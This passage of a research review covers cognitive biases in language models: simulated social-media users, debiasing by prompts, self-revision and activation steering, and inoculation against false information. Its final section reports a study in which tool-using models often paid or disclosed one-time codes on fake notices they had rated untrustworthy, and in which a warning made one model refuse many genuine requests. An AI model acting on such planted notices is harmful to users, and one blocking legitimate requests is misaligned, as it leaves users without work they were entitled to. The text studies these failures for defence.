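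In networks with two models, the model behind an agent accounted for 10.2 percent of the variation in how many comments its posts received, and the persona accounted for 8.6 percent. In networks with four models, the model accounted for 31.7 percent and the persona for 5.6 percent. In matched runs, the same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B played it and 8.9 when Mistral's Magistral Small did. A researcher who saw only one of these versions might attribute the persona's popularity to its personality or opinions.

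Even the layout of a persona can change the outcome of a simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Every persona described a strategic player trying to maximise their payoff, but the researchers wrote the description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

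GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The layout made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a study of DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect.

Simulation results can reasonably depend on some details of the setup. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the starting network had slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between such agents rose from 46 to 54 percent. Real networks also vary in how many of these links they have, so the change helps show which networks a conclusion applies to. But a result that depends on whether text is formatted as a paragraph or a list is an artefact, because the format changes nothing about the people in the simulation.

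Ye and colleagues propose that the stronger the conclusion researchers want to draw, the more thoroughly they should check their simulation. Researchers exploring an idea should at least show that the result does not depend on one prompt, model or random run. Those explaining why a social pattern arises should also vary the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and how they measure the outcome. Advice on policy needs the strictest checks. Li and colleagues used one model and one set of feed settings, so by this standard their simulation can help researchers choose which changes to test on people, but it is not strong enough evidence for a platform to decide which to adopt.

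### Simulation as a cheap first screen

The main argument for simulated users is their lower cost. Participants in the three surveys that Choi and colleagues used were paid about $15,000 in total, and a field experiment also needs special software or a platform's cooperation. A simulation can compare several ideas under identical conditions without exposing anyone to harmful content. Li and colleagues present their simulation as a way to choose which ideas to test in human experiments, not to replace those experiments.

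Larooij and Törnberg (2025) are more sceptical in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Rule-based simulations were already difficult to validate. As Ye and colleagues summarise their argument, language models may make agents more realistic but also bring cultural biases, random variation, sensitivity to prompts and inner workings that researchers can't inspect.

Convincing writing can hide these problems. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point to a test in which judges talked to both a person and a model, and mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time. This shows that the model can talk like a person, but not that it makes decisions for the same reasons. The researchers consider simulated people well suited to games and training exercises, and acceptable for exploring ideas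 if the results hold across prompts and models. They would use language models to explain causes only as parts of a simulation with explicit rules. They see no adequate basis for using simulated people to make precise forecasts, such as predicting election results.

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) argue that researchers should measure how realistic their agents are before running a simulation. They had a small Llama model write replies in the style of real X users, then compared them with what those users had written. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many word sequences two texts share. In English, the model scored 0.019 with examples in the prompt and 0.239 after further training on users' posts and replies. In German, the same training raised the score only from 0.005 to 0.021.

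They conclude that prompting alone is often not enough, and that an agent validated in one setting may fail in another. Their data came from the most active users, who may be easier or harder to imitate than others. Shared wording is also a narrow test, since a person could express the same opinion in different words. They measured only single posts and replies, so the study can't show whether a long discussion between such agents would develop realistically.

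Checking realism and checking robustness catch different mistakes. The exaggerated link between belief and sharing appeared with all three of Choi and colleagues' prompt formats, so it would have seemed robust in an audit that varied only the format, and the error was revealed only by comparing the simulated users with people.

A first screen can also reject good ideas. If researchers test only the changes that a simulation ranks highly, they will never discover that people would have responded well to one it ranked last. Li and colleagues suggest recording a simulation's predictions before running the human experiment. Including a few low-ranked changes in that experiment would show whether people respond better to the changes the simulation ranked highly.

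## Methods for reducing biased judgement in models

Simulated users need human biases, but an assistant that helps with medical or business decisions is usually better without them. Developers can try to reduce an assistant's biases by changing the prompt, having the model revise its answer, training it further or altering its internal activations. Bini and colleagues, Kraishan, and Xiao and Yu tried simple instructions, which had small or uneven effects.

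### Rewriting the prompt

In an early method called self-help, a language model rewrites a prompt to remove whatever might bias its answer, then answers the new version. For example, it might rewrite "Should we reject this applicant?" as "Should we admit or reject this applicant?" Echterhoff and colleagues introduced self-help in 2024 as part of BiasBuster, a framework for testing and reducing biased decisions by language models.

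*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticises the self-help method for rewriting prompts without first diagnosing the bias. In the paper's own method, the model decides whether a prompt contains a bias, analyses any bias it finds, rewrites the prompt and repeats these steps if necessary. Earlier methods worked well on prompts with one bias but poorly on prompts with several. The new method had higher average accuracy, but its extra steps require more requests to the model for every answer.

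Both methods rely on the model to distinguish misleading details from useful ones. For example, if a homeowner's question includes a surveyor's valuation, a model that treats the valuation as an anchor and deletes it has removed the best evidence in the prompt.

### Telling the model to be objective

A developer can also keep the original prompt and add a general instruction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CogBias* with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, telling the models, for example, to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes".

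The instruction's effect differed by type of bias. On judgement problems from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, the researchers counted how often a model gave matching answers to the treatment and control versions. The instruction raised this share from 17.7 to 24.3 percent for framing but lowered it from 42.8 to 21.8 percent for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. Across the judgement problems, the share fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

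The fall in the number of matches does not necessarily mean the models became more biased. The control prompts apparently lacked the instruction, so an instruction that shifted answers to both versions equally would also reduce the number of matches. Including the instruction in both versions would avoid this problem.

The instruction seemed to work best on the tendency to pick the first option in a list, where a measure of independence from position improved by 40.5 points. But in the paper's example, the researchers also shuffled the options when they added the instruction. A model that always answers that living standards will "get better" will look biased toward the first option if that answer always comes first, and shuffling alone will remove this apparent bias.

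### Questioning the answer

Another method is to have the model revise its answer, rather than to change the original prompt. *Could you be wrong* (2025) takes its title question from research on reducing bias in people and asks it after the model has answered. The paper notes that GPT-4o can describe omission bias in detail and recognise it in its own output. The question could also make a model abandon a correct answer, as all 15 models in the UNESCO and University College London experiment often did when researchers pushed back. A fair test therefore needs to include both correct and incorrect first answers.

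*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* uses a separate model to detect biased verdicts by models that grade other models' output. The paper argues that these judges have a limited ability to reflect on their own verdicts. The detector examines each verdict and, if it finds a bias, gives the judge reasons to reconsider. The method also works with commercial models that customers can't retrain.

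### Detecting a bias and adding a warning

In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, presented in May 2026, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues tested both the detection and correction of cognitive bias. They took 937 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as navigation and cause and effect, and made three extra versions of each by adding a sentence that supported the wrong answer. In the first version, the user believed that answer but was curious what the model thought. In the second, a recent news article had given that answer, and in the third, everyone else had given it.

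All five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, became less accurate with these hints. Accuracy fell the most when the hint was the user's own opinion. It usually fell further when the hint came after the model had answered, although the timing made little difference for Qwen 2.5.

The researchers then gave three other set-ups some background reading on cognitive biases and asked them to say which hint, if any, a prompt contained. They scored each category with

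F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of prompts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of prompts deserving the label that receive it. The best detector, the reasoning model QwQ, scored 1.00 for hints about what everyone else said and 0.91 for the news article, but only 0.12 for the user's opinion. It often classified those prompts as unbiased. Each type of hint always used the same sentence, so the high scores may not carry over to other wordings.

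Finally, QwQ generated a warning for each biased prompt, explaining the bias and encouraging the model to think critically. Adding the warning after the hint raised average accuracy in all five models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were more accurate than they had been without any hint, which the researchers attribute to more reflective reasoning.

Another explanation is that the hint was always wrong. With only two possible answers, a model that takes the warning as a sign that the hint is false can choose the other answer and be right every time. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of questions correctly without a hint. If the warning makes it choose the opposite of the hint in 40 percent of cases and ignore the hint in the rest, its accuracy will be

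0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%

If the hints had all been correct, the same behaviour would have produced an accuracy of 45 percent (0.6 × 75). An experiment with equal numbers of correct and incorrect hints would show whether the warnings improve reasoning or just make models contradict the user. It should also include warnings on prompts without hints, because a detector in everyday use will raise false alarms.

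### Asking for several estimates

People can often improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two, which psychologists call the crowd within. The method works when the errors partly cancel. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and the correlation between errors is ρ, the error variance of an average of n estimates is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging five estimates reduces the variance by 40 percent if the correlation between them is 0.5, but by only 4 percent if it is 0.95. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the estimates share, such as a shift toward the same anchor.

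In autumn 2026, Jhang compared two answer formats on models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the first, a model gave a single number. In the second, it gave five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and a program calculated the weighted average. For one question, Jhang described a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and asked how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent in the first format. In the second, it gave estimates from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

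The five estimates came from a single response, so each could influence the next, whereas people in the original research usually made theirs at separate times. The table shows how the second format changed the results.

| Judgement | Change when models gave five estimates |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on a random number | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120B |
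| Predicting as if the outcome were unknown | Predictions moved toward the known outcome, by 4.5 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort |
| Accepting an outcome already reported | Error rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120B but fell by 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Using background frequencies | Error rose by 1.0 point in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3 8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Rating two events together as likelier than one of them | No confirmed change |
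| Favouring an existing arrangement or default | No confirmed change |

The anchoring and background-frequency results are descriptive, because Jhang's preliminary checks had ruled out formal tests of them for these models. Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, some of which did not compare formats. Only one found an effect reliably larger than the minimum worth caring about. In that test, gpt-oss-120B's error increased on questions where the prompt had already said that the event happened and the right answer was 100 percent.

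The scale's upper limit may explain part of that increase. No estimate can exceed 100 percent, so any variation among the five estimates lowers their average. A similar problem arises when a model can calculate the right answer to a base-rate question, since any alternative it adds will be wrong.

The second row is harder to interpret. People who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it, but when models gave a single number, their predictions moved away from the known outcome. The five-estimate format moved them back toward it, which could bring them closer to an unbiased answer or carry them past it.

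A later experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Using the weights to average the same estimates, instead of counting each equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 point. The added error therefore came from the request, and a better averaging formula would not have prevented it. A short breakdown of the calculation left almost no error.

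### Training models in prejudice-reduction exercises

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, training and self-revision, using exercises that psychologists developed for people. The study concerns social stereotypes, such as the belief that women are too emotional to lead. It did not test anchoring, framing or other errors of judgement that don't involve a social group.

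The researchers turned five exercises into procedures of three steps each.

| Exercise | Steps for the model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, replace it with a fairer view |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who defies it, add details about that person |
| Individuation | Focus on the individual, gather details about them, adjust the first judgement |
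| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, imagine their experience, use it in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

In the leadership example, counter-stereotypical imaging leads the model to describe Jacinda Ardern's handling of crises as prime minister of New Zealand. The last exercise is less suited to a chatbot, which has no past meetings to recall and must invent one.

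Llama 3.3 70B wrote the training material, which paired biased statements, actions and events with corrections that followed the procedure's steps. Each training run used 500 of these examples and 100 ordinary ones. For demonstrations, the researchers put the procedure in the prompt, with or without a worked example. For self-revision, the model answered freely and then applied the procedure to its own answer. The researchers tested three models on five sets of questions about stereotypes and compared the results with 11 existing methods.

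Self-revision reduced bias most. Self-revision alone and self-revision after training had the two best average ranks on all three models. Training alone reduced bias less, and less consistently. Demonstrations worked best without a worked example, and adding one sometimes made results worse.

Most versions of self-revision did not reduce accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. The exception was the version with a worked example, which lowered accuracy on one test in two of the models. Some older methods reduced bias as much as self-revision but made the models much worse at reasoning. The main drawback of self-revision is that the model must generate a second response to every question.

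After training only on examples about gender, Llama 3.1 8B showed up to 14.8 percent less bias on questions about groups the training did not cover. This is evidence that the model learned more than a list of forbidden statements about women and men.

All five exercises worked about equally well, even though psychologists designed them to work in different ways. The particular exercise may matter less than having the model look for a stereotype and write a second answer. To test this, researchers could compare the exercises with a plain request to check the answer for unfair assumptions, using the same number of steps. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that scores might have improved because the answers suit the tests better, without any change in how the model processes social information.

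Results on stereotypes may not carry over to cognitive biases. A model can recognise a stereotype as a claim in the text, but an anchor may be just an ordinary number. In the *CogBias* tests, instructions against bias improved the score on questions about stereotypes by 5.9 points but lowered the score on judgement problems.

### Subtracting a direction from the activations

CoBRA, the toolkit for setting the biases of simulated users, can add a direction to a model's activations to strengthen a bias. Huang and colleagues subtract one to weaken it. They write pairs of prompts that contain the same task but opposite advice. For example, one prompt says that options listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other says that order is no guide to quality. They run the model on both and record its activations after the last token of each prompt. The direction is the difference between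 the two averages:

v = average h with advice favouring the bias − average h with advice against it

They scale v to a length of 1. While the model answers a new question, a program changes the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, to

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. This requires no further training, but it does require access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers.

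The first attempt showed how easily this method can find the wrong direction. Only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction to avoid bias, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process meaning, so it was probably detecting the instruction. When both prompts contained advice, the classifier still reached 97.8 percent accuracy. But the two prompts gave opposite advice, so the classifier may be recognising the advice rather than a bias in the model's judgement.

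Huang and colleagues report that steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They also report almost no loss of general ability in Llama, but they measured this at a steering strength of 0.1, while the large reductions in Llama's bias required strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. The next table gives the results at the settings they used for the 25 ability tests.

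| Type of bias | Llama: strength | Llama: cut in bias | Llama: ability (points) | Qwen: strength | Qwen: cut in bias | Qwen: ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 |
| Presentation of information | 0.1 | 5% | +0.3 | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Stereotypes | 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Order of answer options | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 |

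Qwen's biases from stereotypes and option order fell by about 15 percent with little loss in performance, the best results in the table. Steering against its judgement biases did much more damage, lowering its score on a test of medical knowledge by 50.5 points. The less biased model would therefore be a much worse choice for a hospital.

A more serious problem is that the calculated direction did not clearly reduce bias more than random directions did. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5. For judgement biases in Llama, the share of biased answers fell by 0.121 with the calculated direction and by 0.111 with random ones. Across the two models and four types of bias, the calculated direction did better in five cases and random ones in three, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A direction calculated for one type of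 bias also worked almost as well on the others.

Huang and colleagues still believe that their directions capture something about bias, because the average effect was slightly larger. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that any large enough disturbance reduces the number of biased answers. In an early check, a strength of only 0.5 reduced accuracy on questions such as "What is the capital of France?" from 100 to 6.7 percent. A model in that state might give fewer biased answers because it gives fewer sensible answers of any kind.

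### How a lower score can hide worse judgement

Damaging a model's general ability can improve its bias score without improving its judgement, and so can overcorrecting. If a method changes a framing effect from 0.3 to −0.3, the effect is just as large, but a test that counts only shifts in the human direction will show no bias.

A model can also appear less biased because it has become less responsive to everything. One that always estimates 50 percent will never show anchoring, and one that always answers "cannot be determined" will never express a stereotype on an ambiguous question. The stereotype test that Huang and colleagues used therefore includes a second version of each story that states the answer. If a model still answers "cannot be determined", it has ignored the evidence.

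In one of Jhang's experiments, the five-estimate format made gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 3.8 Flash respond less to a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The recommendation was relevant, so responding less to it is not obviously an improvement. In another experiment, models answered less accurately on scales shorter than 0 to 100, even though they repeated numbers from the question much less often, which might look like weaker anchoring.

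To separate useful from harmful influence, Jhang presented the same numbers in two ways, as the output of a random-number generator and as figures from a reliable source. The influence of each is

index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the numbers are 4,500 and 2,000, and the model's estimates are 3,300 and 2,700. The index is 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25, so the estimates moved a quarter as far as the numbers did, on a proportional scale. Jhang calls the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number the model's source selectivity.

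If a model scores 0.25 for random numbers and 0.60 for reliable ones, its selectivity is the difference, 0.35. A correction that lowers only the random-number score, to 0.05, raises selectivity to 0.55. A correction that lowers both scores to 0.05 reduces selectivity to zero, but the two corrections would look equally good in a test that used only random numbers. A model that already knows the answer can reasonably ignore both kinds of number, so this measure is most useful for questions the model can't answer from memory.

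### A test plan for developers

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that estimates car repair costs for an insurer and wants to know whether a new prompt reduces anchoring. The developer has reports on 150 past claims with known final costs.

Each claim needs five matched versions. One is the plain report, two add either a high or a low number that a computer drew at random, and two present the same numbers as estimates from a mechanic who inspected the car. Everything else stays the same. The battery by Malberg and colleagues can provide further tests, though problems drawn from the assistant's own work matter more.

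The developer uses 50 claims to choose and adjust the prompt, then tests the final version once on the other 100. The two groups should differ in the kinds of damage and the wording of the reports, because a prompt tuned on one template may work only on that template. If the developer keeps changing the prompt after seeing the results on the 100 claims, those claims no longer provide an independent test.

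Researchers also need to check whether the new prompt reduces ordinary accuracy. They can use the plain reports to see whether the estimates are still close to the true costs, and a separate set of 1,000 questions about policies and procedures to look for losses elsewhere. If the new prompt switches 4 percent of those answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.04/1,000), or 0.6 percentage points. The test could then detect a loss of two points but not a loss of half a point.

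The developer should decide in advance what counts as success. They might require the influence of random numbers to fall by at least 0.10, without reversing, while ordinary accuracy and the influence of the mechanic's estimate stay about the same. Collecting ten answers to each version of a claim reduces random variation, but the sample size is still the number of claims, because answers about the same claim aren't independent. If the change in the index has a standard deviation of 0.2 across claims, the standard error of the average change with 100 claims is 0.02, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.10. The developer should count refusals separately.

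The table shows invented results for two possible prompts.

| Measure on the held-out claims | Current prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of a random number | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Influence of a mechanic's estimate | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Average error on plain reports | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 91% | 91% | 88% |

The developer should choose prompt A, even though prompt B has the lowest anchoring score, because prompt B makes the assistant disregard the mechanic and estimate costs less accurately.

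Developers should retest a correction after every model update, because one that helps one version of a model may do nothing for the next, or make the bias worse. Asking for five estimates reduced anchoring in one of Jhang's models and increased it in another, and Huang and colleagues found that directions calculated for Llama and Qwen had almost nothing in common. The developer should run the new model both with and without the correction, since it may no longer need one. Each test should also include some new claims, in case the old ones have entered the model's training data.

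Companies that release models could publish the same measures in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. With only a bias score, a customer could not tell prompt A from prompt B.

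## Warnings and prebunking against false information

A model can also make a bad decision because something it read was false. General methods for reducing bias fit this problem poorly. A model should ignore an irrelevant anchor, but a notice that a payment deadline has moved matters if it is true, so the model has to judge whether it is true and act accordingly. To protect assistants that can take actions such as sending payments, researchers have borrowed a method psychologists developed to help people resist false claims.

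### Inoculation in people

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. People who see a weak version of a misleading argument and its refutation should better resist a stronger version later. The method starts by warning people that someone may try to mislead them. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains that the threat raised by this warning should make people want to defend themselves. Prebunking adds a weakened example of misleading content and explains what is wrong with it.

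Early inoculations protected people against particular arguments. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) instead taught people to recognise techniques that many false stories share, such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. This training can be designed without predicting the next false claim.

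The field study *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) showed young British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video included a weakened example of the technique, a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. Later, 403 people who had watched at least half of the video and 403 who had not seen it judged another headline. Of the viewers, 59.6 percent recognised the manipulation, compared with 38.2 percent of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the difference was 22 points.

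Only about 1 percent of the users invited to the poll answered, and the researchers could not assign people to the groups fully at random. The poll also used only one headline, which was manipulative, so someone who had learned to call every headline manipulative would have answered correctly.

### Better judgement or more distrust

An intervention can reduce belief in false claims by helping people tell true claims from false ones, or by making people more skeptical of all claims. Suppose a reader believes 80 of 100 true headlines and 50 of 100 false ones. One kind of training lowers these numbers to 78 and 25, and another lowers them to 55 and 25. A test with only false headlines would score the two kinds of training equally.

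Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the two effects. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The reader starts with a d′ of 0.84. The first training raises it to 1.45, while the second leaves it at 0.80 and only makes the reader harder to convince.

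Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more sceptical overall. Researchers still dispute this, because some interventions may mainly make people more likely to call any headline false.

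### Labelled falsehoods as training data

Developers can inoculate a model through its prompt or its training. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes a prompt with both parts of an inoculation. The prompt warns the model that a text may hide malicious intent. In place of a refutation, it includes an analysis of that intent, which a language model writes using a list of common types. People normally receive the refutation before they see the misleading message, but this analysis can address the message itself.

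Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, used training instead. They collected 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers, labelled each as false and paired it with a correction. They then trained four small models on these claims and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that false claims made up 5 percent of the examples. On average, the models rejected 76.0 percent of 200 new false claims after training, up from 45.8 percent before. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent.

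The researchers also varied the dose in one model, Mistral 7B.

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Because the first row is the original model rather than one trained only on the ordinary questions, some of the gain at 2 percent could come from the extra training. The further gains at 5 and 10 percent are better evidence that the false claims helped. The protection carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 percent of false health claims, 68.5 percent of false science claims and 61.8 percent of false political claims.

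The rejection test contained no true claims, so it has the same weakness as the Instagram poll. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they did not measure how often the models rejected true statements.

Published corrections may protect models without special training by developers. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from influence operations. Even one published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. Like McGuire's early inoculations, a fact-check protects against a particular claim. It also can't help until someone has checked that claim.

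Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko also took up the idea for models in *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues cite this paper and the work by Raza and colleagues as approaches that protect models during training. Kanaan and colleagues asked whether such defences change what models do as well as what they say.

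### Acting on distrusted notices

Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices with the help of language models and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or private details such as passwords, and 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. In one case, a bank notice says an account is locked, and the user asks the assistant to submit an account number and a one-time code through a linked form.

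The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, it then received the user's request and four simulated tools for submitting a form, sending a payment, messaging contacts and adding a calendar event. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model made a complete tool call containing the harmful details. They also ran the test without the rating question.

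| Model | Harmful actions, no rating asked | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions on notices rated 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

The last column shows how often each model acted on notices that it had rated untrustworthy. Even Gemini, the most cautious model, acted on more than a quarter of them. Higher ratings did make action more likely in every model except Qwen3, but low ratings often failed to prevent it.

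Leaving out the rating question raised harmful actions by an average of 15 points, with a rise of 27 points for notices about payments and private details and 7 points for other notices. The question is therefore a mild defence, and a test that begins with it makes models look safer than they would be in ordinary use.

### Why low ratings did not stop the models

Much of the gap comes from the models obeying the user. In another version of the test, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their original level, and on notices rated 1 to 3 they fell from 67 to 27 percent. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less often overall.

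Making the notices look more suspicious had much less effect. The researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 notices without changing what they asked for. The average rating fell by almost one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Models still acted on 64.6 percent of the rewritten notices that they had rated 1 or 2.

The kind of action requested mattered more. Gemini refused every request involving payments or private details. It acted on 48 percent of the notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated them only 1.7 on average. It may refuse more because it recognises a dangerous kind of request than because it doubts the notice.

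Some of these actions are easier to defend than the word "harmful" suggests. If a user asks for a calendar entry, an assistant might reasonably add it and say that the notice looks doubtful, but the scoring treated this the same as adding the entry without comment. The models also had no way to check claims such as whether an office had changed its opening hours. These reasons do not justify the four open models' payments and disclosures, which they made in 34 to 99 percent of such cases.

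The pattern also appeared with real attacks. Kanaan and colleagues adapted 104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages to the same test. The open models acted on 65 to 99 percent of the claims and messages they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 45 percent of all the fact-checked claims but only 5 percent of the text messages.

### A short warning and its cost

The researchers then added a 44-word forewarning to the prompt, calling messages about urgent deadlines, account verification and fees "a common vector for fraud" and telling the model to verify them independently before acting. Two longer prebunks added model-written examples and refutations. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used notices that, like the test notices, instructed the reader to do something. The table gives results with the rating question included.

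| Model | Harmful: no defence | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: prebunk with reports | Harmful: prebunk with instructions | Genuine requests completed: no defence | Genuine requests completed: forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
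| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

In every model except Qwen3, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points compared with an unrelated message as long as the prebunks. The change in Qwen3 could be due to chance. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning in any model.

For Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and blocked 41 correct actions per 100 genuine ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common false notices are. If q is the share of notices that are false, H is the cost of a harmful action and G is the cost of failing to carry out a genuine request, the warning is worth using when

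q × 0.22 × H > (1 − q) × 0.41 × G

When half of all notices are false, the warning does more good than harm if a harmful action is more than about 1.9 times as bad as missing a genuine notice. When one notice in 100 is false, a harmful action must be about 185 times as bad. A stolen payment might be that bad, but Gemini already refused all the payment requests without the warning. The warning helped only with notices about schedules and procedures, where harmful actions fell from 48 to 12 percent.

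If the warning had improved the models' judgement, d′ should have risen. When an action is counted as acceptance, Gemini's d′ fell from 1.78 without the warning to 1.43 with it. The fall may be due to chance, but d′ did not rise in any of the other three models that the warning helped either. This calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width and is imprecise when a rate is close to 100 percent, as several are here. Even so, the warning seems to have worked mainly by making the models less willing to act.

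The forewarning and both prebunks improved how well all five models' credibility ratings distinguished false notices from genuine ones, including those of Qwen3, which still acted on almost all of the false notices. A developer who measured only credibility would have concluded that the defences worked in every model.

The wording of the forewarning may partly explain why it disrupted genuine requests. It included an instruction to verify claims through an official channel, but none of the four tools could do that, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have had to leave some genuine requests unfinished. Repeating the test with a tool for contacting the organisation would show whether the models can use a warning more selectively.

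### Why the examples added nothing

The weakened examples may have been poor. When the researchers checked 150 of the report-style texts that their system had produced and accepted as misinformation, they judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. A prebunk built on such texts contains little to refute. This can't be the full explanation, because the prebunk with false instructions did no better.

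A smaller, earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that a good example can help some models. They wrote 20 false notices themselves and tested each five times. In Gemma 2 27B, the forewarning lowered harmful actions from 77 to 44 percent, and a prebunk with a handwritten example lowered them to 23 percent. Correct actions on genuine requests stayed at 90 percent or above. But the handwritten example had no clear advantage in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than the forewarning.

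For the same 20 notices, people graded Gemma 2 27B's written replies instead of its tool calls. A prebunk reduced the number of replies that acted on the false claim from 14 to 8. The average credibility rating rose slightly, from 3.95 to 4.05, so the ratings alone would have suggested that the prebunk failed.

### Training models to refuse false notices

Kanaan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the correct action. Control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on the real attacks and on 203 genuine requests.

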